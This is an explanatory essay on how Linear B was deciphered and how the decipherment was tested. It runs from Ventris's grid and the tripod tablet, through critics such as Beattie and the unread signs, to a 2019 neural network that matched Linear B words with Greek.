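The chariot tablets offered two more examples. The word 08-60-02-15-04-13-06 began with something like *a-r?-r?-m?-t?*, which reminded Ventris of *harmata*, "chariots". It is a participle ending in *-me-na*, a very common type in Greek, but he could not see this without the right sound for sign 13. He read the phrase 08-60-26-57 08-30-57-39 as *a-ra-ru-ja a-ni-ja-phi*, "fitted with reins". Both words have good parallels in Greek, and the ending *-phi* is frequent in Homer. Ventris wrote that "the Greek chimera" was raising its head again.

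This phrase also corrected sign 60, which he had put in the *i* column in February but which here had to be *ra*.

Despite these successes, Ventris counted sign 78, the joined-on "and", as evidence against Greek. The Greek equivalent is *te*, but 78 was not in the *t* row. He did not know that Greek had once had a *kw* sound, as Latin has in *quattuor*, "four", where later Greek has *tettares*. The older form of *te* was *kwe*, like Latin *-que*, and the tablets spell it *qe*. Sign 78 did not fit *te* because the Greek was older than the form he knew. If Ventris had been free to choose each sign's sound separately, he could have read 78 as *te* and never noticed the problem.

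Ventris ended the note with a warning that the Greek approach would probably reach a dead end or "dissipate itself in absurdities". Meriggi agreed when he read it. He thought the note still worked more with Etruscan than with Greek, and he did not find the readings of Knossos, "boy" and "total" compelling. He admired Ventris for asking the question at all but finished reading a little disheartened. His opinion began to change only in July, when Ventris sent out an *Experimental Vocabulary*, which Chadwick says had 553 entries, including proper names. Meriggi thought that so many words with suitable meanings could hardly be an accident, though he still wanted to test them in context.

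### The announcement on the radio

Ventris had changed his own mind sooner. Chadwick says Ventris kept testing the Greek readings while copies of the note were still in the post, and found to his astonishment that he could not avoid them. The exact date is uncertain, but he said nothing about Greek in a letter to Bennett on 7 June, and sent him the new sounds on 18 June. Nash describes an evening in early June when Ventris kept his dinner guests waiting, then came out of his study saying he was certain of it. It is not known what convinced him, but Nash suspects it was the word for "and". By 18 June he was giving 78 the value *pe*, which is wrong but closer, since the old *kw* sound became *p* in some Greek words.

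One of the guests, Prudence Smith, had just finished a degree in classics and taken a job at the BBC. By Nash's account, she persuaded her sceptical colleagues to let Ventris announce the result on the air. He spoke for about twenty minutes on the Third Programme on 1 July, to mark the publication of *Scripta Minoa II*. After describing the script and his method, he said he had concluded in the last few weeks that the tablets "must, after all, be written in Greek". He called it a difficult and abbreviated Greek, five hundred years older than Homer.

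He gave listeners four Greek words he had found in the texts: *poimen* ("shepherd"), *kerameus* ("potter"), *khalkeus* ("bronze-smith") and *khrusoworgos* ("goldsmith"). He also translated eight phrases. But he could offer no proof in such a talk, and according to Judson he had assigned sounds to only about two-thirds of the signs. He said that many of the tablets were as incomprehensible as before.

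The broadcast made little impression, by Chadwick's account. He heard it himself and doubted the claim, since so many others had failed. The word for "goldsmith" made him more hopeful because it contained the sound *w*. Most Greek dialects had lost that sound by classical times, but a dialect this old should still have it, and someone who merely forced later Greek onto the tablets would probably have left it out. Chadwick went to see Myres, who was also sceptical but had some of Ventris's notes, and copied the latest version of the grid.

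## Testing whether the reading was right

Chadwick had good reason to distrust the grid he copied from Myres's notes. People had been publishing readings of the Cretan scripts for more than twenty years, almost all of them worthless. He feared that Ventris's Greek words would only vaguely resemble Greek. Anyone judging a claimed decipherment has the same worry, and can learn from the earlier failures what to look for.

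### Readings that could not fail

Gordon and Stawell both began by deciding what object each sign depicted. Because they could choose the object, and often its name, they were bound to get some kind of text. Chadwick notes that Gordon turned one tablet upside down and mistook a picture of a chariot frame for a vase on two feet pouring out liquid.

Three people read the 241 signs of the Phaistos Disk with this sort of freedom and produced three unrelated readings. Gordon found a lord who walked on wings and smote dogfish. Stawell found a prayer to the goddess Rhea. Ktistopoulos, whose counts of Linear B signs were useful, thought the language was Semitic and found praise of a supreme deity and a mention of the white of eggs.

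Persson's reading of the jar from Asine looked better because it included *po-se-i-ta-wo-no-se*, a plausible Cypriot spelling of "of Poseidon". But the other words on the jar looked little like Greek, and even this spelling was wrong for the period, since the clerks who wrote Linear B spelt it *po-se-da-o-no*.

In a 1953 book, the Bulgarian linguist Vladimir Georgiev argued that the tablets were largely in archaic Greek with a strong mixture of an older language. He read words that resembled Greek as Greek and could assign the rest to the older language, so no tablet could count against his theory. He translated a phrase on one Knossos tablet as "to the great grandmother-eagle". Scholars now read it as "in the month of Karaerios", and the two readings give every sign a different sound. Georgiev later accepted Ventris's decipherment.

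The German scholar Ernst Sittig had a more serious method. In about 1950 he assumed that the unknown language of some inscriptions in the Cypriot script was related to the language of Linear B. He matched signs that were similar in shape and about equally common in the two scripts. He considered fourteen of his identifications certain, and three of them were right. Chadwick thought the idea was good, but the languages were unrelated and Sittig had too little text for reliable counts.

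Chadwick allowed that a guess can be right, but he argued that guesswork gives a reading no probability of its own, so the decipherer has to confirm it on texts that he did not use to reach it. Such a test could have shown that Sittig's fourteen signs were wrong, but it could not have refuted Gordon's or Georgiev's readings, because their methods would have yielded some reading of any text.

### The spelling rules of 1953

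Ventris and Chadwick published "Evidence for Greek Dialect in the Mycenaean Archives" in the *Journal of Hellenic Studies* in the autumn of 1953. They avoided claiming to have deciphered the script. They gave sounds for 65 signs and marked seven as tentative. One was completely wrong, and a few others needed small corrections.

They also published the rules by which, in their view, the clerks had fitted Greek into open syllables. These are the main ones:

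| Greek sound | What the clerk wrote | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *k*, *g* or *kh* | A *k* sign | *ka-ko* for *khalkos*, "bronze" |
| *p*, *b* or *ph* | A *p* sign | *pa-ka-na* for *phasgana*, "swords" |
| *t* or *th* (*d* had its own signs) | A *t* sign | *to-ra-ke* for *thorakes*, "corslets" |
| *l* or *r* | An *r* sign | *do-e-ro* for *doulos*, "slave" |
| *i* after another vowel in the same syllable | Usually nothing | *po-me* for *poimen*, "shepherd" |
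| *l*, *m*, *n*, *r* or *s* at the end of a word or before a consonant | Usually nothing | *pa-te* for *pater*, "father" |
| *s* before a consonant at the start of a word | Nothing | *ke-re-a* for *skelea*, "legs" |
| Most other consonants directly before a consonant | A sign with an extra vowel, usually that of the next syllable | *ku-ru-so* for *khrusos*, "gold" |

The clerks also did not distinguish long from short vowels, and they generally left out *h*. With these rules Ventris could read a whole line from Pylos. It begins *pu-ro i-je-re-ja do-e-ra* and records fourteen women there, slaves of the priestess, "on account of sacred gold".

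Ventris and Chadwick had worked out the spelling rules from words they had already identified as Greek. This is a reason for doubt, because someone forcing Greek onto the tablets would also have needed rules for dropping awkward consonants. Chadwick answered that the rules, though unexpected and unwelcome, form a pattern. Greek words can end only in a vowel or in *n*, *r* or *s*. The clerks left out those three consonants at the end of a word and also at the end of a syllable inside a word, where they omitted *l* and *m* too. Someone rescuing bad readings one at a time would probably have ended up with a different excuse for each. One rule in the article did turn out to be such an excuse. It let the clerks drop an initial *w* before a consonant, and Ventris and Chadwick withdrew it when they found that it rested largely on mistaken etymologies in the dictionaries.

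### Seventy syllables for one sign

Critics objected that under these rules one sign could stand for as many as seventy syllables. In *ka*, for example, the consonant may be *k*, *g* or *kh*, and the vowel may be long or short. The syllable may end with the vowel or continue with *i*, *l*, *r*, *s* or *n*, and an unwritten *s* may come before it. A rough count is therefore 3 × 2 × 6 × 2, or 72 syllables. If every sign were as ambiguous, a three-sign word would have more than 300,000 possible readings.

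The same concern troubled specialists who were inclined to believe Ventris. Bennett wrote to him in July 1952 that he disliked Ventris's freedom to supply missing consonants. The French scholar Pierre Chantraine, a leading expert on the Greek language, thought such a coarse script made it too easy to produce Greek words. He listed difficulties over twenty pages, though he had no doubt that the solution was on the right lines.

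Chadwick replied that the count was too high. Some signs, such as *mi* and *u*, have far fewer readings than *ka*. The reading chosen for one sign also limits the readings of the next. If *pa* in *pa-ka-na* stands for *phas*, the *s* cannot also begin the following syllable. Above all, the result has to be a real word that makes sense in context.

The spelling rules are also ambiguous mostly in one direction. The spelling *ka-ko* might represent many strings of Greek sounds, but applying the rules to *khalkos* gives only *ka-ko*. So if a picture shows what the word ought to mean, the reader can work out the spelling in advance and check whether it is on the tablet. If the reader has no idea what the word should mean, as with most names, the seventy readings are a real problem.

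Some critics went further and doubted whether anyone could have used such a script. Chadwick (1957), in *Minoan Linear B*, mentions that he and Ventris had successfully written each other postcards in it, in imitation Mycenaean Greek. One begins *sa-me-ro pu-pi-ri-jo pa-ro-do-ka*, "today I handed over the book", followed by a word meaning "to the printers". The postcards show that two people who know the spelling and the subject can understand each other, but not that the Bronze Age clerks spelt this way.

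### Two men with the same grid

Chadwick first tested the reading by using the grid himself. He transcribed words from Knossos and Pylos for four days and found 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had not noticed. On 9 July 1952 he told Myres that he was convinced. According to the Cambridge Faculty of Classics' *The Ventris-Chadwick Correspondence*, he then offered Ventris whatever help "a mere philologist" could give.

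Chadwick had also proposed sounds for some signs that were still blank in his copy of the grid. Several matched sounds that Ventris had worked out since sending his notes to Myres. Ventris was pleased, but remarked that a court of law might suppose he had "pre-cooked the material". Chadwick thought that either the sounds were right or Ventris had planted the evidence, and having come to know Ventris, he ruled out the second.

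A third possibility is that both men were making the same mistake. They were using the same grid and both looking for Greek, so their work was less independent than if each had started from nothing. But a shared mistake would not easily make them agree about a blank sign. If the sounds around it had been wrong, each man would have had to come up with a Greek word to fill the gap, and they would probably have chosen different ones.

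For example, Chadwick helped close the gaps by proposing *nu* for sign 55, partly because it produced the name of the god Enualios on a tablet that also named Athena and Poseidon. Ventris replied that he had "a rooted objection to finding gods' names", although the words for "mistress Athena" looked too good to be true. Ventris had put 55 in the row of *s* signs in February, so the new sound corrected the grid.

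### The tripod tablet

In May 1953 Ventris received a letter from Blegen, who had found more tablets at Pylos the year before. They had needed cleaning over the winter, and Blegen had only just tried the new sound values on them. He enclosed a copy of one tablet, now known as PY Ta 641 (PY stands for Pylos). It was a list of pots, and the clerk had drawn each kind and written a description beside it:

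| Words | Greek | Picture and number |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | *tripode*, "two tripods" | Three-legged cauldron, 2 |
| *ti-ri-po* | *tripos*, "tripod" | Three-legged cauldron, 1 |
| *di-pa … qe-to-ro-we* | *depas*, a vessel, "four-eared" | Vessel with four handles, 1 |
| *di-pa-e … ti-ri-o-we-e* | Two vessels, "three-eared" | Vessel with three handles, 2 |
| *di-pa … a-no-we* | A vessel, "earless" | Vessel with no handles, 1 |

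Greek regularly uses its word for "ear" to mean the handle of a pot. The word endings also fit the numbers. Early Greek had a form, the dual, for exactly two of something, and the clerk used it in *ti-ri-po-de* and *di-pa-e*. Blegen asked whether coincidence could be ruled out.

A rough calculation suggests that the reading was right. Wrong sound values would in effect have produced random syllables. With about sixty common signs, the four signs in the first word would then have come out as *ti-ri-po-de* about once in 13 million tries. If a generous reader had accepted a hundred other Greek words for pots, the chance of a match would still have been only about one in 130,000. The probabilities for the other words cannot simply be multiplied in, because some of those words share signs with the first, but "four" and "earless" were further chances for the reading to fail.

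Several details do not fit as well. Homer's word is *depas*, with an *e*, and translators usually render it as "cup", though Nestor's was so heavy when full that most men could hardly lift it. *Qe-to*, the name of a narrow-necked jar, matches no known Greek word, but Bennett suggested that it was an early form of *pithos*, a storage jar. One entry has the dual of "larger" beside the number 1. Chadwick put this down to a slip by a clerk who was already thinking of the next entry, which has the same word and the number 2. Chadwick also had too many possible translations for the phrases describing the tripods. The clearest phrase means "with its legs burnt off". Some critics objected that nobody would list a useless pot, but the clerks at Pylos also listed unserviceable chariot wheels.

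The tablet persuaded people whom the grid had not convinced. Bennett gave up his doubts, and Sittig, who had already abandoned his own decipherment, wrote that the news removed all doubt. When Ventris showed a slide of the tablet in Copenhagen in 1954, the audience applauded before he spoke.

The tablet was a fair test only if Ventris had not seen it when he assigned sounds to the signs. Some critics later claimed that he had. Blegen replied that the fragments were excavated in the same weeks that Ventris was writing Work Note 20, and that nobody could read them until they had been cleaned. The critics then suggested that Ventris had found a similar tablet, used it and destroyed it. Blegen's reply is probably the correction he published in 1959 to an article by Arthur Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh, which Thompson (2019) lists in *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment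 of Linear B*. In the same year Beattie wrote a newspaper article comparing the affair to the Piltdown hoax, a forgery of fossil human remains. Thompson says Beattie never accepted the decipherment.

### Horses, asses and two modern names

In the spring of 1955 Chadwick was sorting trays of damaged fragments in the museum at Iraklion when he found the left-hand end of a two-line tablet. The break ran through a drawing of a horse's head. He took the fragment downstairs to the case that held the tablet with the foals, on which Evans had read and rejected *po-lo*. The two pieces fitted together. The fragment had the first word of each line, *i-qo* and *o-no*, the Greek for "horses" and "asses".

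Two-sign words are easy to match by accident, so *o-no* alone would be weak evidence. But this tablet had three such words, for horse, ass and foal, all beside heads of the right kind of animal. Critics asked why the clerk had not drawn the asses differently from the horses. Chadwick suggested that the script had a standard sign for a horse and none for an ass, so the clerk used the horse sign and relied on the word to show the difference. Nicolas Platon, the director of the museum, had been sceptical, but the join weakened his doubts.

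Later finds provided more tests. A tablet found during road-widening at Mycenae in the winter of 1957–8 lists 24 women, among them *a-re-ka-sa-da-ra* (Alexandra) and *te-o-do-ra* (Theodora). Names are generally weak evidence, but it is hard to dismiss six consecutive signs that read as Alexandra in a list of women.

In some places scholars had transcribed the word for "two" as *wo-wo*, which is not Greek. Ernst Risch of Zürich noticed that the second sign was a mirror image of the first, and proposed that the pair was a single compound sign for *dwo*. A tablet published later confirmed his reading, because it has this sign followed by the figure 2.

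### Forms that Ventris did not know

Before 1952, linguists had reconstructed a good deal of early Greek by comparing the later dialects with each other and with related languages. Chadwick knew these reconstructions and doubted whether Ventris did, so he could check Ventris's readings against them, a test that an amateur could not easily have rigged.

One prediction concerned participles such as "fitted". Greek has a *t* in most of their forms, as in *ararota*, but related languages have an *s* there, and linguists had concluded that early Greek did too. Greek regularly lost an *s* between vowels, so the old form should have had neither consonant, and the tablets have *a-ra-ru-wo-a*. Another prediction concerned the plural of "bigger", which is *meizous* in the dialect of Athens. Linguists had explained the ending as a contraction of *-oes*, and the clerks wrote *me-zo-e*, with the two vowels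 still separate.

Ventris had worried that his readings contained no word for "the". Chadwick told him that linguists expected this, because Greek developed the definite article later. If Ventris had been shaping the texts to fit the Greek he learnt at school, he would probably have found articles in them.

One well-known word contradicted the predictions. Linguists had reconstructed *heneka*, "on account of", as *henweka*, which the clerks should have spelt *e-nu-we-ka*. They wrote *e-ne-ka* several times, so it was not a slip. Either the reconstruction was wrong or the *w* had disappeared for some special reason. Chadwick reported the difficulty without resolving it.

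### Beattie's charge of circularity

The first serious attack appeared a few weeks after Ventris's death. Beattie (1956), in *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script*, accepted as a working assumption that the language was Greek and that the signs stood for open syllables. He also agreed that many words and phrases made sense. But he did not know which of those words Ventris had used to work out the sounds. If Ventris had chosen a sound for a sign so that a word would read "swords", then that reading is not evidence that the decipherment is correct.

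Chadwick admitted that this was a fair objection at first sight. His reply of 1957 repeated that the sounds came from the place names and that the Greek followed. But he also argued that the history did not matter, since the words would confirm each other whatever order Ventris had found them in. He adapted an example from L. R. Palmer, professor of classical philology at Oxford. Imagine an English text in cipher, in which the position of each word shows what part of speech it is:

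| Part of speech | Words in cipher |
|---|---|
| Nouns | XYZ, ZYX |
| Verbs | XY, ZY |
| Adjectives | XYYZ, YZZ |

If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, the words are *god*, *dog*, *go*, *do*, *good* and *odd*. The solver may have started by guessing that XYZ was *god*. That guess fixed the values of all three letters, and the other five words still came out as English of the right kind.

Chadwick overstated the case when he said that a wrong guess would turn the rest into nonsense. Someone who wrongly guessed that XYZ was *dog* would also get *god*, *do* and *go* before reaching *doog* and *ogg*, so four of the six words would make sense. A wrong key can therefore produce a handful of successes. To judge a key, we should check whether the same few values keep working in words the decipherer didn't choose, and how he treats the words that fail.

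Linear B has many more signs than the cipher has letters, but the same thing happens. Suppose Ventris had taken the sounds of five signs from *to-sa pa-ka-na*, "so many swords". Three of them then give *ka-sa-to*, the man's name Xanthos, and two give *pa-sa*, "all". The name of a Cretan town becomes *pa-?-to*, which fits Phaistos. Chadwick then listed eleven words, including "reins", "herald", "bakers" and "bronze". Every sign in the list occurs there at least twice, and all eleven words make sense in the tablets where they appear.

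Beattie's objections to particular words were stronger. Ventris and Chadwick had read the eight-sign word *e-te-wo-ke-re-we-i-jo* as "son of Eteocles" and argued that coincidence was unlikely because eight signs allow 200 billion combinations. Beattie answered that, given 200 billion variations, anything may happen. This gets the probability backwards, since more combinations make any particular one less likely. But he was right that they had quoted the wrong figure. The odds depend on how many different results the two men would have accepted, which they had not counted. Experts did agree about the word, and Szemerényi (1958) disputed only the vowel length in its ending, which the script does not record.

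Beattie also went through a list of spices and found that three of the words, a third of the list by his count, were near misses. One was *ka-da-mi-ta*, where the Greek for "mint" would require *ka-ra-mi-ta*. He was wrong to think these discredited the rest, because a plant's name can easily change in seven centuries, but a near miss should still count for less than an exact match.

Some of Beattie's examples came from his own mistakes. Chadwick pointed out in his reply that one supposedly un-Greek word, *e-u-de-to-qe*, was a misreading of *e-u-ke-to-qe*, which is ordinary Greek for "and declares". Beattie also copied the tripod tablet without the numbers after the pictures, so his readers could not see that the dual forms stood beside the figure 2.

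### Whether the language was really Greek

In July 1957, Ernst Grumach of Berlin suggested that the spelling rules might merely be a convenient way of making foreign words look Greek.

Chadwick's simplest reply was to list words that stand beside a clear picture, including *ti-ri-po* ("tripod"), *a-po-re-we* ("amphoras"), *pa-ka-na* ("swords"), *to-ra-ke* ("corslets"), *ko-ru* ("helmet"), *i-qo* ("horse") and *o-no* ("ass"). Grumach and Beattie disputed what the pictures showed. Chadwick conceded that the corslet was not very clear and that the helmet could be something else, but said nobody could deny that the tripods had three legs. Others found it odd that a clerk would write a word and then draw the same thing. Chadwick compared this to writing "Two Pounds, £2" on an English cheque. The pictures occur only with numbers, as the unit the clerk was counting. One clerk who had no picture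 for cheese combined the signs for the two syllables of *tu-ro* into one.

Nouns alone would not have answered Grumach's objection, because languages borrow them. English has borrowed hundreds of French words for food and clothing without becoming French. Languages rarely borrow grammatical endings, so the Homeric endings that Ventris had already noticed, such as the genitive in *do-e-ro-jo*, "of the slave", are stronger evidence.

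Palmer added an argument that requires hardly any sound values. Ventris had worked out from the position of sign 78 at the end of words that it meant "and". On the tripod tablet, the word that goes with four handles begins with the same sign. The language must therefore have had a word for "and" that sounded like the beginning of "four". Latin has such a pair (*-que*, *quattuor*), and so do Sanskrit (*ca*, *catur*) and early Greek. The argument narrows the choice to a few languages, most of them related, and Palmer's supporters did not claim it settled the matter.

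The American scholar Saul Levin applied a stricter test in 1964. Chadwick called Levin's conditions for accepting a sound value the most rigid imaginable. About half the signs passed, and the rest failed only because they lacked the kind of evidence Levin demanded. Levin concluded that much of Linear B was Greek, but that the tablets also contained another language wherever the values did not produce known words. Chadwick replied that broken texts, clerks' errors, lost vocabulary and proper names would also leave some words unread. Both explanations fit the unread words, but Levin's has the same weakness as Georgiev's, because an unidentified second language can account for any word that cannot be read as Greek.

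### Words that nobody can interpret

Most of the words that scholars cannot explain are names. Chadwick estimated that at least 65 per cent of the sign-groups were demonstrably proper names, and that the true figure was closer to 75 per cent. This estimate does not depend on the decipherment, because the muster rolls show which words are names. Some of those words also appear in fixed formulas on other tablets, and any word that can replace them there is a name too.

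The clerk knew the people on his lists, and he could write *e-ko-to* for Hektor because only one man in the group had a name that would fit. A modern reader can often think of several Greek names for one spelling and has no way to choose between them. Beattie insisted that *qe-ra-di-ri-jo* could not be Greek. Chadwick read it as Telandrios, from the Greek for "far" and "man", and compared it to an English surname "Farmanson". No ancient source records such a name. Chadwick's reading refutes Beattie's claim, but it also shows how easy it is to make a Greek name out of an obscure spelling.

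In 1958 Chadwick cited the name *e-ke-ra-wo*, which belonged to a man of the highest rank at Pylos, as transparently Greek and therefore as evidence that the rulers were Greeks. A new tablet then seemed to spell the name differently, and scholars had also revised the sound of the name's third sign. In 1967 he withdrew the example and replaced it with *a-pi-me-de*, Amphimedes.

New texts still bring puzzles. One fragment from Pylos completed a list of furniture, adding two portable hearths and three words that nobody could explain.

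### Signs that nobody can read

The 1953 article gave sounds for 65 signs. By 2020, 73 of the 87 syllabic signs had agreed sounds, and the other 14 were unknown or disputed (Judson 2020, *Reading Undeciphered Signs*). Scholars had added only eight signs in 67 years because the common signs had been read early and there was so little evidence for the rare ones.

Sign 56 is one of the more likely signs to be deciphered. The clerks described the colour of some textiles as *56-ra-ku-ja* and, in an almost identical context, as *pa-ra-ku-ja*. These are very probably the same word, so the sign should sound something like *pa*. But there is also a man called *56-ru-we* and one called *ko-ru-we*, and if they were the same man, the sign should sound like *ko*. Judson finds no clear evidence that they were, since two men could have had similar names. When Ventris built the grid, he could usually settle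 conflicts like this because the sign also appeared in inflected words, but there is no such evidence for sign 56.

In *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, Judson first studied the signs with known sounds to see which came from Linear A, which the inventors of Linear B had added, and what kinds of syllable each group represented. She could then ask which sounds an unread sign was likely to have, given its origin and the way clerks used it. Most of the unread signs still have more than one possible sound. The rarest, sign 86, had only six known examples in 2020, the year the sixth was published.

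## What the texts supplied and what came from outside

Ventris had no bilingual, but he brought a good deal of knowledge to the tablets from elsewhere. Some of it was so ordinary that nobody would think to list it, such as what a horse looks like. This table sets each result beside the outside knowledge that went into it:

| What scholars found in the tablets | What they brought to it |
|---|---|
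| Division into words | Very little, once they took the upright strokes for dividers |
| A syllabary | The number of signs that other human scripts use |
| Classes of words, such as names, trades and "total" | The habits of palace bookkeeping, and pictures they could recognise |
| Gender | Pictures of men and women |
| Inflection | Experience of how human languages inflect |
| The grid | The same experience, and the assumption of open syllables |
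| No sounds | Cypriot sign values, town names that survived into classical Greek, and Greek itself |

The outside knowledge in every row but the last is general. Anyone who has studied a few languages and seen an account book has most of it, and it would have been just as useful if the tablets had been in Etruscan. The last row depends on knowledge of particular towns, one neighbouring script and one language.

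### Why the grid could not label itself

Suppose a decipherer has a complete and correct grid of fifteen consonant rows and five vowel columns, and knows which fifteen consonants and five vowels the language used. He still has to match the consonants to the rows and the vowels to the columns. The first row can take any of fifteen consonants, the second any of the remaining fourteen, and so on, which makes 15! (about 1.3 trillion) arrangements. The vowels can be arranged in 5!, or 120, ways. The whole grid can therefore be labelled in 15! × 5!, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, ways.

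The internal evidence fits every labelling of the grid's consonants and vowels equally well. If we exchange *n* with *t* and *a* with *o* throughout, *ko-no-so* becomes *ka-ta-sa* and *a-mi-ni-so* becomes *o-mi-ti-sa*. The two names still end in the same sign, the triplets still follow the same pattern, and the masculine and feminine endings still differ only in their vowels. All the evidence behind the grid concerns relations between signs, and the exchange changes none of those relations. Another thousand tablets might have corrected some misplaced signs, but they would not have favoured one labelling over another.

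Real languages make some labellings more likely than others, and Ventris relied on such tendencies when he guessed that sign 08 was *a* and looked for the *i* column. But he knew these tendencies from other languages, and one of them also led him to misread sign 61.

The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of what each piece of outside evidence contributed:

| Evidence | Labellings still possible |
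|---|---|
| The grid alone | 157 trillion |
| Sign 08 as *a*, 06 as *na* and 37 as *ti* | 37 billion |
| Amnisos, Knossos and Tulissos | 363,000 |

The figures are for an ideal grid, with *l* and *r* counted as one consonant. Ventris's own grid had mistakes and split rows, so he could not have calculated the possibilities this exactly. Still, three town names cut the possibilities by a factor of about 100,000, leaving far fewer to rule out with the words for coriander, "boy" and "total".

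Statistics of this kind cannot even establish that a set of marks records a language. *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (2026) presents an invented system of emblems with administrative meanings that is not a language but matches real scripts on the usual measures, such as how often signs occur and how strongly they favour certain positions. The same question arises with the Indus script, from Bronze Age South Asia. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning, in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), notes that scholars have some 4,000 texts and have published more than a hundred attempts to read them. Some researchers now argue that the signs are not writing, while others have used statistics to argue that they are. Linear B offered better evidence than frequencies, because its words changed their endings depending on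 what the clerks were counting.

### Removing the outside help

Ventris could probably have managed without the Cypriot sign values, because the town names also constrain each other. Knossos, written in open syllables, has the same vowel three times. The two middle syllables of Amnisos share a vowel with each other and with the middle syllable of Tulissos. Knossos and Amnisos share an *n*, and all three names end in the same syllable. Someone with the grid and a map of Crete could have looked for three words related in this way without knowing how any sign was pronounced.

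The sign groups 70-52-12, 08-73-30-12 and 69-53-12 are related in exactly this way on Ventris's grid. Apart from the shared last sign, the pattern requires four column matches and one row match, which three unrelated words would produce by chance about once in 9,000 tries. A searcher who tried many towns would have had a greater chance of a false match. He would also have needed the Cypriot spelling habit of filling a gap with the next vowel, so he could not have ignored Cyprus altogether.

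Losing the town names would have done more damage, because they could supply sounds for the signs whatever the language was. Chadwick notes that Knossos was still an important town in classical times, so Greek writers preserved its name. Without town names, Ventris would have had to guess the language first and then see whether it fitted. He might have pursued the resemblance to Greek *-eus* that he noticed in November 1951.

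From 1953 he could also have started with the tripod tablet. The word beside the three-legged cauldrons and the word beside the three-handled vessels begin with the same two signs, which suggests that those signs meant "three". If he had then tried the Greek word for "tripods", its four signs would have labelled four rows and three columns of the grid. But he could not then have used the tablet to test the decipherment, because he would have taken the sounds from it.

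**Recognisable pictures.** The ideograms would have been useful as repeated marks even if nobody had known what they showed. Ventris matched the two spellings of "coriander" because the clerks wrote both beside the same sign, and it didn't matter that the sign looks like a mug. Kober could still have found that one form of "total" went with one set of ideograms and the other form with another set. This would have given her two classes of noun, though she wouldn't have known that one was masculine. Testing the decipherment would have suffered most, because nobody could have checked *ti-ri-po* against a picture of a three-legged pot.

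The totals at the foot of the lists would have been enough to show that the tablets were accounts. Scholars learned more from knowing what clerks record, which let them pick out the probable names of people and towns.

Expectations about content can also mislead. Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley, in the same NASA volume, describe how scholars of the Maya of Mexico and Central America worked out the numbers and the calendar first. Some then supposed that the rest of the writing was mainly mathematics and astronomy. A carved altar at Copan shows sixteen rulers of the city, but it had seemed to show a congress of astronomers comparing the cycles of the sun and moon.

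The grid could not have got far without **experience of inflection**. Kober would have had lists of words with recurring endings, but no reason to think that signs 12 and 41 shared a consonant. The clerks' alternative spellings would still have linked some signs, but the signs in three of Ventris's eight spelling pairs had different consonants. The range of languages an investigator knows matters too. Welsh changes the beginnings of words, so that *pen*, "head", becomes *mhen* after "my", *ben* after "his" and *phen* after "her". Someone who knew only languages like Latin might look only at the ends of the words and miss the pattern.

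A scholar who knew no Greek could have pronounced much of the text on the tablets but understood little of it. He could have identified the towns, the coriander, the sums and the probable classes of many words. Finney and Bentley quote the Maya scholar Michael Coe, who holds that nobody has ever translated a script without knowing the language and gives Etruscan as his example. Linear B fits this rule, but Ventris did not have to know the language at the start. He had sounds for a good part of the grid before he recognised the language as Greek.

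Linear A shows roughly what Linear B would have been like without Greek. Nagy (1963), in *Greek-like Elements in Linear A*, gave Linear B sounds to about 50 Linear A signs of similar shape, and could support 32 of them by comparing the words in which they occurred. Scholars then found *pa-i-to*, the town of Phaistos, in inventories, and *ku-mi-na*, which is close to the Linear B word for cumin, on a clay roundel. Linear A also has pictures and accounts, yet *Neural Representation Learning for Scribal Hands of Linear B* (2021) still listed it among the undeciphered scripts. Scholars can make progress on parts that don't need a language. Corazza (2023), in *Computational methods applied to undeciphered scripts from the Aegean and Cyprus*, used a computer to look for the values of Linear A's fraction signs. But Linear A is an imperfect control, because it lacks both a known relative and a large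 body of texts. Nagy counted no more than 300 inscriptions, while thousands of Linear B tablets come from Knossos alone. With so few texts, Kober's method might have failed on Greek as well.

### A program that starts with Greek

Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, ran the opposite experiment. They tested how much a computer program could recover if it was given Greek at the outset but no pictures, town lists or grid. The 919 Linear B words they used, written with 70 different signs, came from a published lexicon that gives their Greek equivalents. The program received the Linear B words and the Greek words as two separate lists and had to match them.

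The program alternates between two steps. First, a neural network learns to turn Linear B spellings into Greek ones, using the current guesses about which words match. The program then compares the network's spellings with every Greek word and counts the letters it would have to insert, delete or change to make them agree. It chooses the set of pairs that needs the fewest changes in total, allowing each word only one partner. At the start, it treats every pair as equally likely. After each round it resets the network, because a network trained on bad matches tends to get stuck on them.

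Luo and his colleagues also built in the assumption that related words keep their sounds in the same order, so the program penalises a network that jumps about in the word. If *p*ₜ is the position in the Linear B word that the network uses when it writes Greek letter number *t*, the usual penalty is (*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁ − 1)². This is zero when each new letter moves one sign further on. For Linear B they replaced *p*ₜ₋₁ with *p*ₜ₋₂, so that the network should move on one sign for every two letters, which in effect built in the knowledge that the script is a syllabary.

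When every word had a partner, the program matched 84.7 per cent correctly. Luo and his colleagues then imitated Ventris's use of names by cutting the Greek list to 455 names of places, gods and people. They kept all the Linear B words, so about half of those had no partner. The program still got 67.3 per cent right, or roughly 300 names, where random matching would have found hardly any. The spellings alone therefore contain enough information to recover most of the pairs when the correct language is supplied.

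But the program had an easier task than Ventris. Its Greek list came from a lexicon that scholars had compiled after the decipherment, and the researchers removed uncertain translations. Each name on the short list was certain to match one of the Linear B words, whereas Ventris didn't know whether Amnisos was on the tablets. Scholars had also already sorted the signs and divided the words.

The program depended heavily on its built-in assumptions, at least when matching Ugaritic with Hebrew. It scored 65.9 per cent with all of them, zero without the rule about order, and 8.6 per cent without the one-to-one matching of words. The researchers did not repeat this test on Linear B.

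*On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* proposes that a convincing decipherment should, among other things, succeed on texts held back for testing and favor one language over comparable alternatives. It counts the 2019 result among those that have met such standards. The program comes close to meeting the first, since the researchers trained it on a random tenth of the words and tested it on all of them. It doesn't meet the second for Linear B, because Greek was the only language the researchers tried. If they had given it a list of Etruscan words instead, the program would still have returned its best set of pairs, and nobody has shown how much worse those pairs would have looked.

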